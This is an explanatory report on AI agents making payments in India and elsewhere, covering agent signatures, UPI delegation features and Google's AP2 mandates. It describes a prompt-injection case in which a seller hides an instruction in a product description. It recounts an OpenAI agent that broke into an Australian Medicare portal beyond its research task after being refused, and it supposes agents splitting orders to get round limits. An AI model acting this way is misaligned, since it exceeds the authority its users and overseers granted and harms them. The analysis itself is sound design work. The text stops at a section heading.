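None of the official figures isolates the effect of any one measure. The cap is the easiest to rely on, since it limits the monthly loss however the thief got in. The other measures can block the rightful customer as well as the thief. For instance, a liveness check could plausibly reject someone with worn fingers.

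### Synthetic faces, cloned voices and borrowed phone numbers

As UIDAI moves from fingerprint checks to face checks, impostors have more reason to use synthetic images. Photographs of faces are much easier to find than fingerprints, so a face check depends heavily on how well it can tell a live person from a picture or a generated video. India's payment fraud statistics have no category for synthetic faces or voices, so they can't show how often impostors have used them.

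In the best-known case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with synthetic versions of senior colleagues. The call deceived a person rather than an identity check. Voice cloning in India would also have to deceive people, because neither an Aadhaar check nor a UPI payment accepts a voice as proof of identity. A caller might imitate a relative and ask for a one-time code. An agent that acts on spoken instructions would be another target for a cloned voice.

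Recent Indian cases suggest that criminals often don't need synthetic media. Hindustan Times' *Gang held 13 fake health camps in UP, Rajasthan* (2026) reports that Delhi police say a gang held 13 fake health camps in two northern states and gave villagers who enrolled genuine medicines for free or at low prices. Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that the gang allegedly used the villagers' Aadhaar and biometric details to activate more than 3,000 electronic SIM cards. Police linked the cards to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees (about $275,000).

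In another case, a Delhi resident started getting calls about repayments on a loan he had never taken. Someone had changed the phone number linked to his Aadhaar without his knowledge. Police believe the same group used about 50 people's documents to borrow roughly 16 million rupees, according to The Pioneer's *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket* (2026). After such a change, one-time codes go to the thief, who can then pass every check that relies on them. An agent that treats a code as proof of the customer's wishes would also mistake the thief for the customer.

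None of these reports says that an AI agent took part.

### How an agent can identify itself

A shop or bank can learn little from ordinary web traffic about which agent it is dealing with. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. It also found that six presented themselves much like a person using the Chrome browser, and that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A program can put any name in the identifying label that browsers send, so a false agent can easily use a trusted name.

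Websites can also study how visitors behave. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested whether seven browsing agents could be told apart by the traces they left. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared people, simple scripted bots and AI agents as they shopped on a test site. People moved the pointer and scrolled more than the bots and agents did. Four statistical models correctly identified all 24 human visits, and their only errors were confusing bots with agents. Behaviour may therefore show that a visitor is software, at least in a small test, but it is much weaker evidence of whose software it is.

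Digital signatures address that problem directly. Visa, the card network, launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. It works in four steps:

1. **Registration.** The agent's developer applies to Visa. Visa requires developers to enter the agent in its Agent Registry Service and to get approval before moving from test data to real payments.
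2. **A key pair.** The developer creates two linked numbers. The agent uses the private key to sign and keeps it secret. The public key goes into a directory, where anyone can use it to check a signature but not to make one.
3. **A signed request.** When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs the address of the page together with the time, an expiry time, the identifier of its key and a random value called a nonce. It also signs a tag that indicates whether it is browsing or paying.
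4. **A check against the registry.** The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key and tests the signature.

Lohe and Allen list the seven checks Cloudflare runs on a signed request in *Securing agentic commerce*. Cloudflare confirms that the signature fields are present, finds the key, checks that the request has not expired, and rejects a nonce it has seen recently. It then checks the tag, rebuilds the exact text that the agent should have signed, and verifies the signature against it. If anyone has altered a single character of that text, the last check fails. The signature in their sample request is valid for one hour.

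According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), a shop can verify that an agent "is legitimate and has the user's permission to act". The signature is stronger evidence that the agent is legitimate than that it has the user's permission. It proves that whoever signed the request had a registered agent's private key, and that the request was recent and meant for that page. The table is based on the protocol's design and does not report attacks that have happened.

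| What someone tries | Does checking the agent's signature stop it? |
|---|---|
| Uses an approved agent's name without its key | Yes, because the signature fails |
| Sends a copy of an earlier request | Yes, because the nonce is old or the request has expired |
| Uses a copied signature at another shop | Yes, because the signature covers the shop's address |
| Signs with a stolen private key | No, until Visa withdraws the key |
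| Takes over a customer's account with an approved agent | No, this needs a separate check on the customer |
| Tricks an approved agent into a bad purchase | No, because the agent really did send the request |

The signature in Lohe and Allen's sample covers the web address and the details listed above, but not the contents of a shopping basket. Visa has other tools for the customer and the payment, and a signed purchase mandate, which is a separate record, can cover the basket. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that even a signed basket doesn't show that the goods match what the person asked for, and that these systems work only where a merchant has adopted them.

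UPI has no equivalent in operation. NPCI has proposed a Unified Agent Protocol, which some reports call the Unified Agentic Protocol, to register and verify agents. NPCI planned to launch it in September 2026 but put the launch on hold while it works towards RBI clearance, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026).

### Agents that log in as their owners

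A registry can recognise only the agents that present themselves to it. In a speech published on 7 December 2026, RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. asked what happens when an agent uses a customer's legitimate credentials to do something the customer did not intend, and how a bank's monitoring system would distinguish that from a transaction the customer had authorised. As an example, he asked whether a customer who has an AI assistant analyse a month's spending has also allowed it to buy things or move money, according to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026).

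Where the agent runs partly determines how hard the question is to answer. *Mind the Web* (2025) distinguishes agents that work as extensions inside a person's own browser from those that open a fresh browser or run on a remote server. An extension can use accounts the person is already logged in to, and the bank may see her usual device and session. A remote agent starts without the person's logins, so she must log in or give it her credentials, and its unfamiliar device may prompt an extra check.

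Sharing a PIN removes most of the evidence that remains. A stranger guessing a four-digit PIN would be right once in 10,000 tries, so a correct PIN is good evidence against a stranger. It can't separate Alice from an agent that knows her PIN, since both will enter it correctly. Suppose the bank thinks one in ten payments from her account come from her agent. The odds that the agent made a particular payment are then 1 to 9. To update them after seeing the PIN, the bank multiplies by the ratio of the two chances of a correct entry:

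(1 ÷ 9) × (100% ÷ 100%) = 1 ÷ 9

The bank cannot tell from a correct PIN whether Alice or the agent paid. A one-time passcode fails in the same way if the agent can read Alice's messages. Because NPCI's code ties the PIN to a payee and an amount, the bank also has what looks like proof that Alice approved a purchase she may never have seen.

A shared PIN also gives the agent too much power. Alice may have told it to spend up to 500 rupees on vegetables, but the bank enforces only the limits on her own payments. If she wants to stop the agent, she has to change the PIN, and even then the agent may have access to her messages. If she later disputes a payment, the bank's log will show that it was made from her phone with her PIN, and the evidence that could have helped to decide who should bear the loss will be gone.

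A bank could look for software-like behaviour instead. The shopping experiment suggests that this might work in a browser, though it did not test payment apps. Bank customers who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader may also move the pointer very little, so a strict rule could lock out disabled people. Honest agents would have trouble too. In *From bot to buyer* (2025), Visa's product chief, Forestell, says that agents' transactions often trigger the patterns that older fraud systems block. Even a perfect detector would show only that software made the payment, and the bank would still have to find out whether Alice wanted it.

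Giving the agent separate credentials is a better answer. Visa describes payment tokens that replace a card number and that only one agent can use on a customer's behalf. The customer approves her instruction with a passkey, a login secured by her own device, and can later change or cancel the instruction. The payment record can then identify the agent, and she can withdraw its access without replacing her card. This comes close to meeting Swaminathan's request that banks establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits and let customers monitor, restrict or revoke its authority. Separate credentials don't stop an agent from using the customer's ordinary login, so banks would also have to make them easier to use than a shared PIN.

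### The costs of a registry

Whoever runs a registry decides which agents to admit. VentureBeat reported that when Visa launched its protocol, it did not disclose its detailed criteria, how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took. Visa's current instructions are clearer about the technical steps, which include several enrolments and a certification stage. A large company can complete these steps more easily than a charity building an agent for pensioners. *AI Identity* (2026) recommends making entry simpler for small deployments while keeping strong checks for high-risk decisions.

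Opening the registry to everyone creates a different problem. ERC-8004, a standard for agent identities on the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks, lets anyone register without permission. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that after the standard went live in January 2026, many addresses each registered a single agent and a few each registered dozens. The single registrations were consistent with people trying to collect free tokens. Such entries can still prove that two requests came from the same key, but they provide little evidence of whether the agent deserves trust.

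A payment registry needs to be more like a company register, with a person or firm answerable for each entry. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this comparison and estimates that each check of an agent's credential will take 100 to 300 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable for a purchase, but it would add up if every small step required a check.

Registries can also make people easier to track. If a customer consents, Visa's protocol lets an agent give a shop her e-mail address, phone number, loyalty number or a reference to her payment account. Shops that receive the same reference could combine their records of her. A company that checks agents' signatures, such as Cloudflare, may see even more because it handles visits to many shops. Cloudflare stores public keys after first use, so Visa's directory need not receive a request for every visit, but Cloudflare still sees each one. *Evolution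 of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) notes that some registry designs let developers keep part of an agent's description private, but this does not by itself hide where the agent has been.

Assigning keys to agents involves a compromise between privacy and control. If each customer's agent had its own key, the bank could block one agent without affecting the others, but the key could also be used to track the customer. A single key shared by all customers of a product would reveal less about each of them, but a thief who stole it could pose as any customer's agent, and withdrawing it would cut off every customer's agent at once.

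Criminals in India have already targeted people whom an identity system trusts. In 2022 a minister told parliament of attempts to get into Aadhaar's authentication system with copied fingerprints of authorised operators, according to Business Today's *Attempted unauthorised access to Aadhaar's authentication system reported* (2022). A stolen agent key would be similarly valuable to criminals, because every request signed with it would look genuine. The registry would have to withdraw the key quickly, and companies that had stored a copy would have to stop accepting it. Until then, a thief with only the agent's key could browse shops as an approved agent, but should not be able to obtain the customer's payment details unless she approved it with her passkey.

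## Lending payment authority to an agent

An account holder can let an agent shop for her without giving it her PIN. UPI has two features that let her delegate limited authority to spend, and the first Indian trials of agent payments use them. UPI Circle lets someone else pay from her bank account. Reserve Pay sets money aside for one shop, which collects it over several purchases.

### UPI Circle

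NPCI created UPI Circle for people who depend on cash because they do not manage money through an account of their own. The circular that launched it, NPCI's *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024), calls the account holder the primary user and the person who borrows her account the secondary user. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. The primary user scans the other person's QR code or enters their UPI ID.
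2. She picks that person from the contact list on her phone. Apps have to restrict typing in a number by hand.
3. She chooses partial or full delegation. Under partial delegation, the secondary user starts a payment and she completes it with her PIN. Under full delegation, the secondary user can complete it alone.
4. She sets spending limits.

For full delegation, NPCI allows at most 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month, with a total limit of 5,000 rupees during the first 24 hours. Partial delegation has the normal UPI limits after the first day, since the primary user approves every payment herself. Secondary users must unlock their own app with a passcode, fingerprint or face. Their payments appear in the primary user's app and on her bank statement. Her bank also receives a file that identifies the secondary user, which it would not get if the two shared a PIN.

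In October 2025 NPCI opened UPI Circle to software and connected devices. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's summary of the circular, describes the rules for a program acting as the secondary user. The account holder links the software through her UPI app and confirms the link with two separate proofs of identity. The bank that brings the software onto UPI must first examine its security and must also check the user's mobile number, for example with a one-time code. After that, the account holder does not have to approve each payment. The software's bank and her own bank both check identifiers for the device or the user every time, and her bank must do so before it debits the account.

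The spending limits are the same as for a human delegate. Software can pay only merchants in India, so it cannot send money to a private individual. One account holder can link up to five devices or programs, which adds up to 75,000 rupees a month if each has the full allowance. NPCI has to authorise each kind of device or software, and it had not published a list when Khaitan & Co wrote their summary in November 2025.

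Some of these rules suit a smartwatch better than an AI agent. For instance, the two devices must be physically close to each other during linking, and it is unclear what this means for an agent on a remote server. On BHIM, an app run by an NPCI subsidiary, a full delegation to a trusted contact can last up to five years, according to Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity*. A developer may replace the model behind an agent several times in five years, whereas a trusted contact will remain much the same person. If agents get the same term, an account holder could end up giving payment authority to software quite unlike what she approved.

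### Reserve Pay

Reserve Pay began in 2024 under the name Single Block Multiple Debits. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* defines it as reserving a set amount with a merchant and then making several payments from that amount. The money can come from a bank account, a credit card or an approved credit line.

The customer authorises the block once. Her bank holds the money, and the merchant requests a debit whenever it delivers something. Razorpay, an Indian payment company, tells businesses in its documentation that they can take these debits without further authentication by the customer. The block ends when the merchant has used it up, it expires or the customer revokes it. Any unused money then becomes available to her again.

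Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* limits a block to 10,000 rupees and 90 days. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, cites a September 2026 Reuters report with the same limits (10,000 rupees is given as $105.44). Reuters' sources said both limits could change for agents. According to javajack's *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of NPCI's rules, the 10,000-rupee limit applies to each merchant separately, and a customer can have only one active block per merchant. The index also states that the customer's bank must notify her when anyone creates, changes, debits or revokes a block, and when it expires.

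In UPI Circle, the bank knows which delegate asked for the payment, but in Reserve Pay the request comes from the merchant. No check on who placed the order appears in the published descriptions of Reserve Pay. If a customer and her agent both shop at the same online grocer, her bank may see two identical debits.

### The ChatGPT pilot and P3P

On 9 October 2025, the day after NPCI opened UPI Circle to software, it announced a pilot with Razorpay and OpenAI for shopping inside ChatGPT. The online grocer BigBasket was among the first merchants, and Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank handled the banking. Razorpay (2025) gave the example of a user who asks for the ingredients of a Thai-style vegetable curry for four. The agent searches BigBasket's catalogue, shows options and places the order after "a single confirmation". Customers would be able to track payments and revoke the agent's access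 immediately.

The company's blog, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*, described a looser arrangement in which a customer would say "Order my usual groceries" and the assistant would buy them without a PIN or one-time code. The customer in the curry example has a chance to notice that the agent picked the wrong noodles, but here she may not see the groceries until they arrive. The payment could look the same to her bank in both cases.

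The pilot started as a private test, and the partners planned to turn it into a full product over the following months. NPCI has also demonstrated purchases through AI platforms such as Google's Gemini. In that pilot, an agent could pay in response to a spoken or typed command, a user-defined routine, or an event, according to FF News' *NPCI Showcases Live Demonstration of Agentic AI-based IoT Payments with UPI*.

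In June 2026 the payment company Pine Labs launched P3P, a protocol that lets AI agents make purchases without the customer confirming each one. The customer authorises a mandate once, and the agent then browses, chooses, negotiates and pays. Pine Labs advertised this as "No human authentication. No interruption. No friction" (ANI, *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions*, 2026). The first service to use P3P was Gullak, a digital gold platform, where customers can have an agent buy gold when the price reaches a target.

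The condition Gullak's customers set, that gold is below a target price, is easy to state and check. But P3P extends UPI's existing mandates, and the UPI limits described above concern sums, dates and merchants, so Gullak's software or the agent's probably has to check the price. If that software misread the price, UPI could still process a payment within the mandate.

### The Unified Agent Protocol and its delay

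NPCI's proposed Unified Agent Protocol (UAP) would replace separate arrangements like these with a national standard. *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle on 1 September, cites sources who expected UAP to build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and to begin with cheap, frequent purchases such as groceries. It might later cover orders triggered by a sale or investments made at a chosen price. Customers would set rules for when an agent may pay and how much, and the system would include spending limits, identity checks and an audit record. NPCI also plans liability rules.

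UAP centres on a register of approved agents and the companies that run them. Like Visa's registry, it would not settle whether the customer agreed to a purchase or who is responsible for a mistake, as 蕃新聞's *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out. The report says the register could eventually also cover cards and bill payments.

NPCI was due to present UAP at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai in September, but the payments industry heard only late the evening before that the launch was off. Two people aware of the decision told Business Standard that NPCI would work on the concerns for a few months and then ask the RBI for clearance again. The open questions included how to protect users and who might be liable when "agents go rogue". One person said that existing guidelines are written for human users, and that the industry needs enforceable ones for agents.

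The delay affects the national standard, but companies can still offer agent payments using the older features. P3P was already running. In the meantime, UPI can enforce mostly the same conditions for an agent as for a human delegate or a shop.

### Groceries below 2,000 rupees a week

Suppose Alice gives her agent the instruction from Seth's example, to keep her groceries below 2,000 rupees a week. She then uses Reserve Pay to block 10,000 rupees with an online grocer, so she won't have to authorise anything for five weeks. On the second day, the agent orders food worth 9,000 rupees. Perhaps it misread a pack size or decided that a bulk discount justified the larger order.

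The grocer asks for 9,000 rupees. The payment goes through because the block is active, the merchant is the right one and the block holds enough money. Alice has spent four and a half weeks' grocery money in one order, and 1,000 rupees remain in the block. Such a debit is normal for Reserve Pay. PayU's *UPI Reserve Pay*, a guide for merchants, gives a very similar example, in which a shop takes 9,200 rupees from a 10,000-rupee block during a sale and the other 800 go back to the customer.

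UPI Circle would have stopped this order because 9,000 rupees is above its limit for a single payment, but it would have allowed two orders of 4,500 rupees. The table compares Alice's wishes with the conditions in each feature's published rules.

| What Alice wants | Reserve Pay | UPI Circle with full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only from this grocer | Enforced, since the block is for one merchant | Any Indian merchant is allowed |
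| Buy only groceries | Not enforced | Not enforced |
| Spend under 2,000 rupees a week | Only if she blocks 2,000 at a time | No weekly limit, only a monthly one |
| Place no very large order | Limited only by what is left in the block | At most 5,000 rupees per payment |
| Buy the usual items at sensible prices | Not enforced | Not enforced |
| Stop after a while | Ends within 90 days | Lasts until she ends it or the term runs out |

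Alice could come closer to enforcing her weekly limit with the tools she has. If she blocked only 2,000 rupees and made a new block each Monday, UPI itself would reject any spending above that amount at that grocer. But she would have to authorise a block every week, and she uses an agent largely to avoid such chores.

Alice could also lower the monthly limit in UPI Circle, since NPCI lets the primary user choose the maximum. A limit of 8,000 rupees would cover four weeks of groceries, but the agent could still spend it all in the first week. That would be four times what she intended for the week, compared with seven and a half times at the full 15,000-rupee limit. Partial delegation is the safest choice because she enters her PIN for each order and can refuse any that looks wrong, but it also leaves her with the most work.

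A rule limiting the agent to certain types of shop seems technically possible, because NPCI already sets different payment limits for merchant categories such as travel and insurance. It would not fully restrict spending to groceries, since many supermarkets also sell phones and televisions, and UPI handles the payment without the grocer's list of what was bought.

Other companies in the chain can add their own limits. The agent's developer could store the 2,000-rupee limit, or the grocer could offer a weekly cap in its app. These limits work only if the company applies them correctly. If the agent keeps the limit itself, the same software that misread the pack size must also detect that the order is over the limit. UAP's planned rules on when and how much an agent may pay would let the payment system catch the 9,000-rupee order, but they would still allow an order for 1,900 rupees' worth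 of the wrong food.

### Meant authority and recorded authority

Alice's problem comes from the difference between the authority she meant to give and the authority UPI recorded. Let M be the set of payments Alice would be happy with, and R the set the system will let through. Ideally, M and R would be identical.

The dangerous payments are those in R but not in M. The 9,000-rupee order is one, and so is a cheap order of something Alice dislikes. An agent that makes such a payment has gone beyond what she wanted without breaking any rule her bank can see.

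Payments in M but not in R fail although Alice wants them. By the sixth week her 10,000 rupees are gone, and the agent can't buy ordinary groceries until she makes a new block. If she switches to weekly blocks of 2,000 rupees, an order for 2,100 in the week of a family wedding will fail too. A tighter limit usually lets through fewer payments she doesn't want but stops more that she does, so no single limit will be right for every week.

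Some of the difference arises before any payment system is involved, because Alice's instruction is imprecise. She did not say whether toothpaste counts as groceries, whether the limit includes delivery charges or when the week begins. An agent has to guess or ask what she meant, and its guess may change after an update. Even a payment system that worked perfectly could enforce only an interpretation of her instruction.

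Alice's instruction loses detail at each step. She has a kitchen and a budget in mind, the agent receives one sentence, and the bank receives a merchant, an amount and an end date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to preserve more of the instruction by putting it in a signed record.

With UPI Circle, the account remains in the primary user's name and she remains liable, according to Bar & Bench's legal commentary *UPI on Internet of Things*. In a dispute, her bank's record would show that she had linked the delegate and that the payments were within limits she had accepted. Her 2,000-rupee instruction might exist only in a chat history held by the agent's developer.

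### The confused deputy

In the grocery example, nobody misled the agent. When somebody does, the result can be what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, in which a program has legitimate powers and someone without those powers leads it to use them on their behalf.

The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988, after an incident at the American computing company Tymshare. The company had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. A customer asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

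The computer had confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but had not checked whose request the compiler was carrying out. A stricter identity check would not have helped, because nobody was pretending to be the compiler.

A shopping agent is in a similar position. It has the authority to pay on Alice's behalf, and it reads pages written by people who want her money. A seller could hide a line in a product description telling AI shoppers to add an expensive gift box. This is prompt injection, in which an AI model treats a third party's text as an instruction and acts on it. If the agent complied, the seller would have used Alice's authority without stealing anything from her phone, and the bank would receive a correct request from an approved delegate for an amount within the limit.

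How much an attacker could gain depends on which feature the user had set up. A Reserve Pay block can pay only the merchant the user chose, so a stranger would have to sell through that merchant to profit. A block with a small grocer is therefore fairly safe, but one with a marketplace that hosts thousands of sellers is less so. Under UPI Circle, the agent could pay any merchant in India, so a fraudster who had registered as one could receive up to 5,000 rupees at a time. The October 2025 rules do prevent the agent from paying a private person.

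Reserve Pay creates another possible deputy on the merchant's side. A large shop may hold blocks from many customers and can debit them without further authentication. If the shop let an AI assistant issue those debits, one customer might persuade the assistant to charge an order to another customer's block. This would closely resemble the Tymshare incident, with the assistant in the compiler's place. The reports on the Indian pilots describe no such case.

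The usual remedy is to give the program a narrow permission with each task, instead of a broad one that it holds all the time. The compiler could then have saved the customer's output only where the customer was allowed to save files. Alice's agent would likewise get permission to pay for this week's basket at this grocer, and could not use that permission to buy a gift box somewhere else.

### The Medicare portal breach

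An agent can also act outside its authority without being tricked. The clearest case on a national system happened in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Most of what is known comes from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

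OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a Medicare statistics service without an account or password. The service is run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare.

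The portal publishes statistics, so some of what the agent retrieved was public. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the government confirmed in September that the agent had also obtained non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, other personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

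This case differs from the grocery order and the confused deputy because nobody had given OpenAI's agent any right to the non-public files, whereas Alice's agent had the power to pay and used it badly. OpenAI's agent was reportedly instructed to do research, but permission to work on a task does not include permission to use every source that might help with it. A human researcher refused by one agency would normally apply for access or use the published figures.

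The case is limited evidence about shopping agents because it involved a statistics website and no payments, and the agent lacked protections that a commercial product would normally have. But it shows that an agent with an ordinary task may respond to a refusal by looking for another way in. A payment agent might do something similar on a smaller scale. If UPI Circle refused a 9,000-rupee order, the agent could split it into two orders of 4,500, or use Alice's PIN if she had ever shared it. A limit therefore gives more protection if her bank enforces it than if it exists only in the agent's instructions.

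Discovery was slow as well. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address for public tip-offs. Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email was sent.

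Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The company apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then examined the government's own handling in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures, which were designed and tested for malicious attacks, were not suited to recognising a novel incident of this kind. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time.

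Alice would probably hear about her 9,000-rupee order much sooner, because her bank has to notify her of each Reserve Pay debit, but the grocer would already have the money by then.

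## What a signed agent-payment mandate proves

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a purchase leaves signed records of the basket and of what the user had allowed. As in Visa's protocol, each signature shows which private key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. AP2 also uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash.

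Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026, which lets an agent pay while its user is away, for example to buy tickets the moment they go on sale, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. FIDO is an industry association that develops open standards. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so they built a test system for *Beyond the Mandate*. The evidence on AP2 therefore comes from its specification and laboratory tests, not from real purchases.

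### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Job | Can an AI model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase | Yes, normally |
| Merchant | Signs the basket it is offering and checks that the agent may buy it | Yes |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Holds the user's payment methods and releases one for this purchase | Yes |
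| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment and checks that it belongs to this basket | Yes |
| Trusted surface, such as an approval screen | Shows the user what she is authorizing and obtains her consent | No |

Even when an AI model performs a role, ordinary code with predictable results must do the checking. One company may perform several or all of the roles, which leaves fewer independent parties doing the checks.

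A mandate in AP2 is a digitally signed record of what someone authorized. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each has a closed form, which authorizes one specific purchase, and an open form, which sets limits in advance.

### A purchase with the user present

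One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pet rabbit for $150. Suppose Alice wants the rabbit and has her phone in her hand. The purchase then follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent puts the rabbit in a basket. The merchant signs a record of the goods and the price, called the Checkout, and the agent picks one of Alice's cards from those the credential provider offers.
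2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. The trusted surface shows both to Alice, asks for something like a fingerprint, and signs them on her behalf.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token that works only for this purchase.
4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with its current basket and asks the processor for the money.
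5. The processor checks that the Payment Mandate inside the token refers to the same Checkout.
6. The processor signs a Payment Receipt for the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant signs a Checkout Receipt for the agent. Each receipt records success or an error and contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

The key that signs in the second step may not belong to Alice. In one arrangement, an outside issuer that merchants trust gives her a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with it. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after Alice approves. The signature then proves that the company's key signed the mandate, and everyone else has to trust the company's word that Alice saw the screen. AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing this key.

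### How one hash ties the payment to the basket

Let C be the Checkout that the merchant signed and H the hash function. Both closed mandates contain the same value:

h = H(C)

If somebody changed the order to two rabbits for $300, the Checkout would become C′ and H(C′) would not equal h, so the merchant and the processor would refuse the purchase. A thief who copied Alice's Payment Mandate could not attach it to another basket either.

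The hash also protects Alice's privacy. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the payment-side record lists the payee, the amount and the card, but identifies the basket only by its hash. A payment company might try to identify the purchase by hashing likely baskets until one matched. AP2 blocks this by requiring the Checkout to include something unpredictable, normally a signature with a random element.

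As a result, the credential provider cannot tell whether Alice is buying a rabbit or a guitar. Only the merchant, who profits from the sale, compares the goods with what she authorized. In a dispute, someone with both mandates can recompute the hash, but AP2 leaves others to decide who must keep the records, for how long, and how to retrieve them.

### A purchase with the user away

The documentation's fullest example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. Alice approves the purchase in advance, and the agent completes it without her.

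| Step | Who signs | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sets limits and leaves | The trusted surface, for Alice | Alice reads the limits and confirms them | Open mandates for one pair of these sneakers, from one shop, for at most $200 |
| The agent fills the basket | The merchant | The agent looks for open mandates that fit the basket | A Checkout for one pair at $199, with 30-day returns |
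| The agent commits to buying | The agent, with its own key | The agent's software makes sure it has no other purchase pending under these mandates | Closed mandates, each containing a hash of its open one |
| The agent asks for the card | Nobody | The credential provider checks the signatures, the payee and the amount | A token for this purchase |
| The agent places the order | Nobody | The merchant checks the basket against the open Checkout Mandate, and the processor checks the payment | The merchant now holds both Checkout Mandates |
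| The purchase ends | The merchant and the processor | The agent matches the receipts to its mandates | A Checkout Receipt and a Payment Receipt |

The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them would also need the matching private key to use them. In the example, they expire after an hour, and the agent signs the closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after Alice's approval. The agent provider signs the open mandates in this example with its own key, so the evidence that Alice agreed is the provider's word.

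The agent does not have to reveal every limit to everyone. If Alice had approved five shops, the agent could show each merchant only that merchant's own entry. A merchant that cannot tell whether the basket meets a limit must refuse the basket, and can ask for Alice to approve the final version herself.

### What an open mandate can limit

An open Checkout Mandate can list permitted merchants and products. An open Payment Mandate can restrict the payee, the payment method, the amount of each purchase, the total budget, the frequency and the dates.

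A basket must contain one matching item for each product the mandate requires, and nothing else. In one of the documentation's examples, a user authorizes one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. The merchant can check a basket by counting three things: the items the mandate requires (r), the items in the basket (b), and the most basket items that can be matched to requirements, using each item and requirement at most once (m). The basket passes only if r = b = m. The last row of the table adds a gift box to the example.

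| Basket | r | b | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes and socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Red shoes and blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fails |
| Red shoes only | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Red shoes, socks and a gift box | 2 | 3 | 2 | Fails |

This rule, which has no counterpart in UPI, would catch a seller who hid an instruction telling agents to add a gift box. But the merchant matches products by code, so Alice can't authorize just "groceries". She or her agent would have to list every acceptable brand of rice, and an ordinary order could fail because the shop had given a new pack size a new code.

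Alice's limit of 2,000 rupees a week is also hard to express in a mandate. She could allow one purchase a week of at most 2,000 rupees, which would stop the 9,000-rupee order but also a second small order in the same week. AP2's budget allows several purchases, but it covers the whole life of the mandate and does not reset weekly. Alice could sign a new open mandate with a 2,000-rupee budget every week, but that is the same chore as making weekly Reserve Pay blocks. Developers can define new kinds of limits, but a merchant or payment company that does not recognise one must treat it as failed.

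The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single purchase in the currency's smallest unit, such as cents, and the sneaker example gives $200 as 20000. Another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents, and the budget example appears to use whole dollars. A developer who confused dollars with cents could set a limit 100 times too high or too low, and the signature would still be valid.

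### Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates

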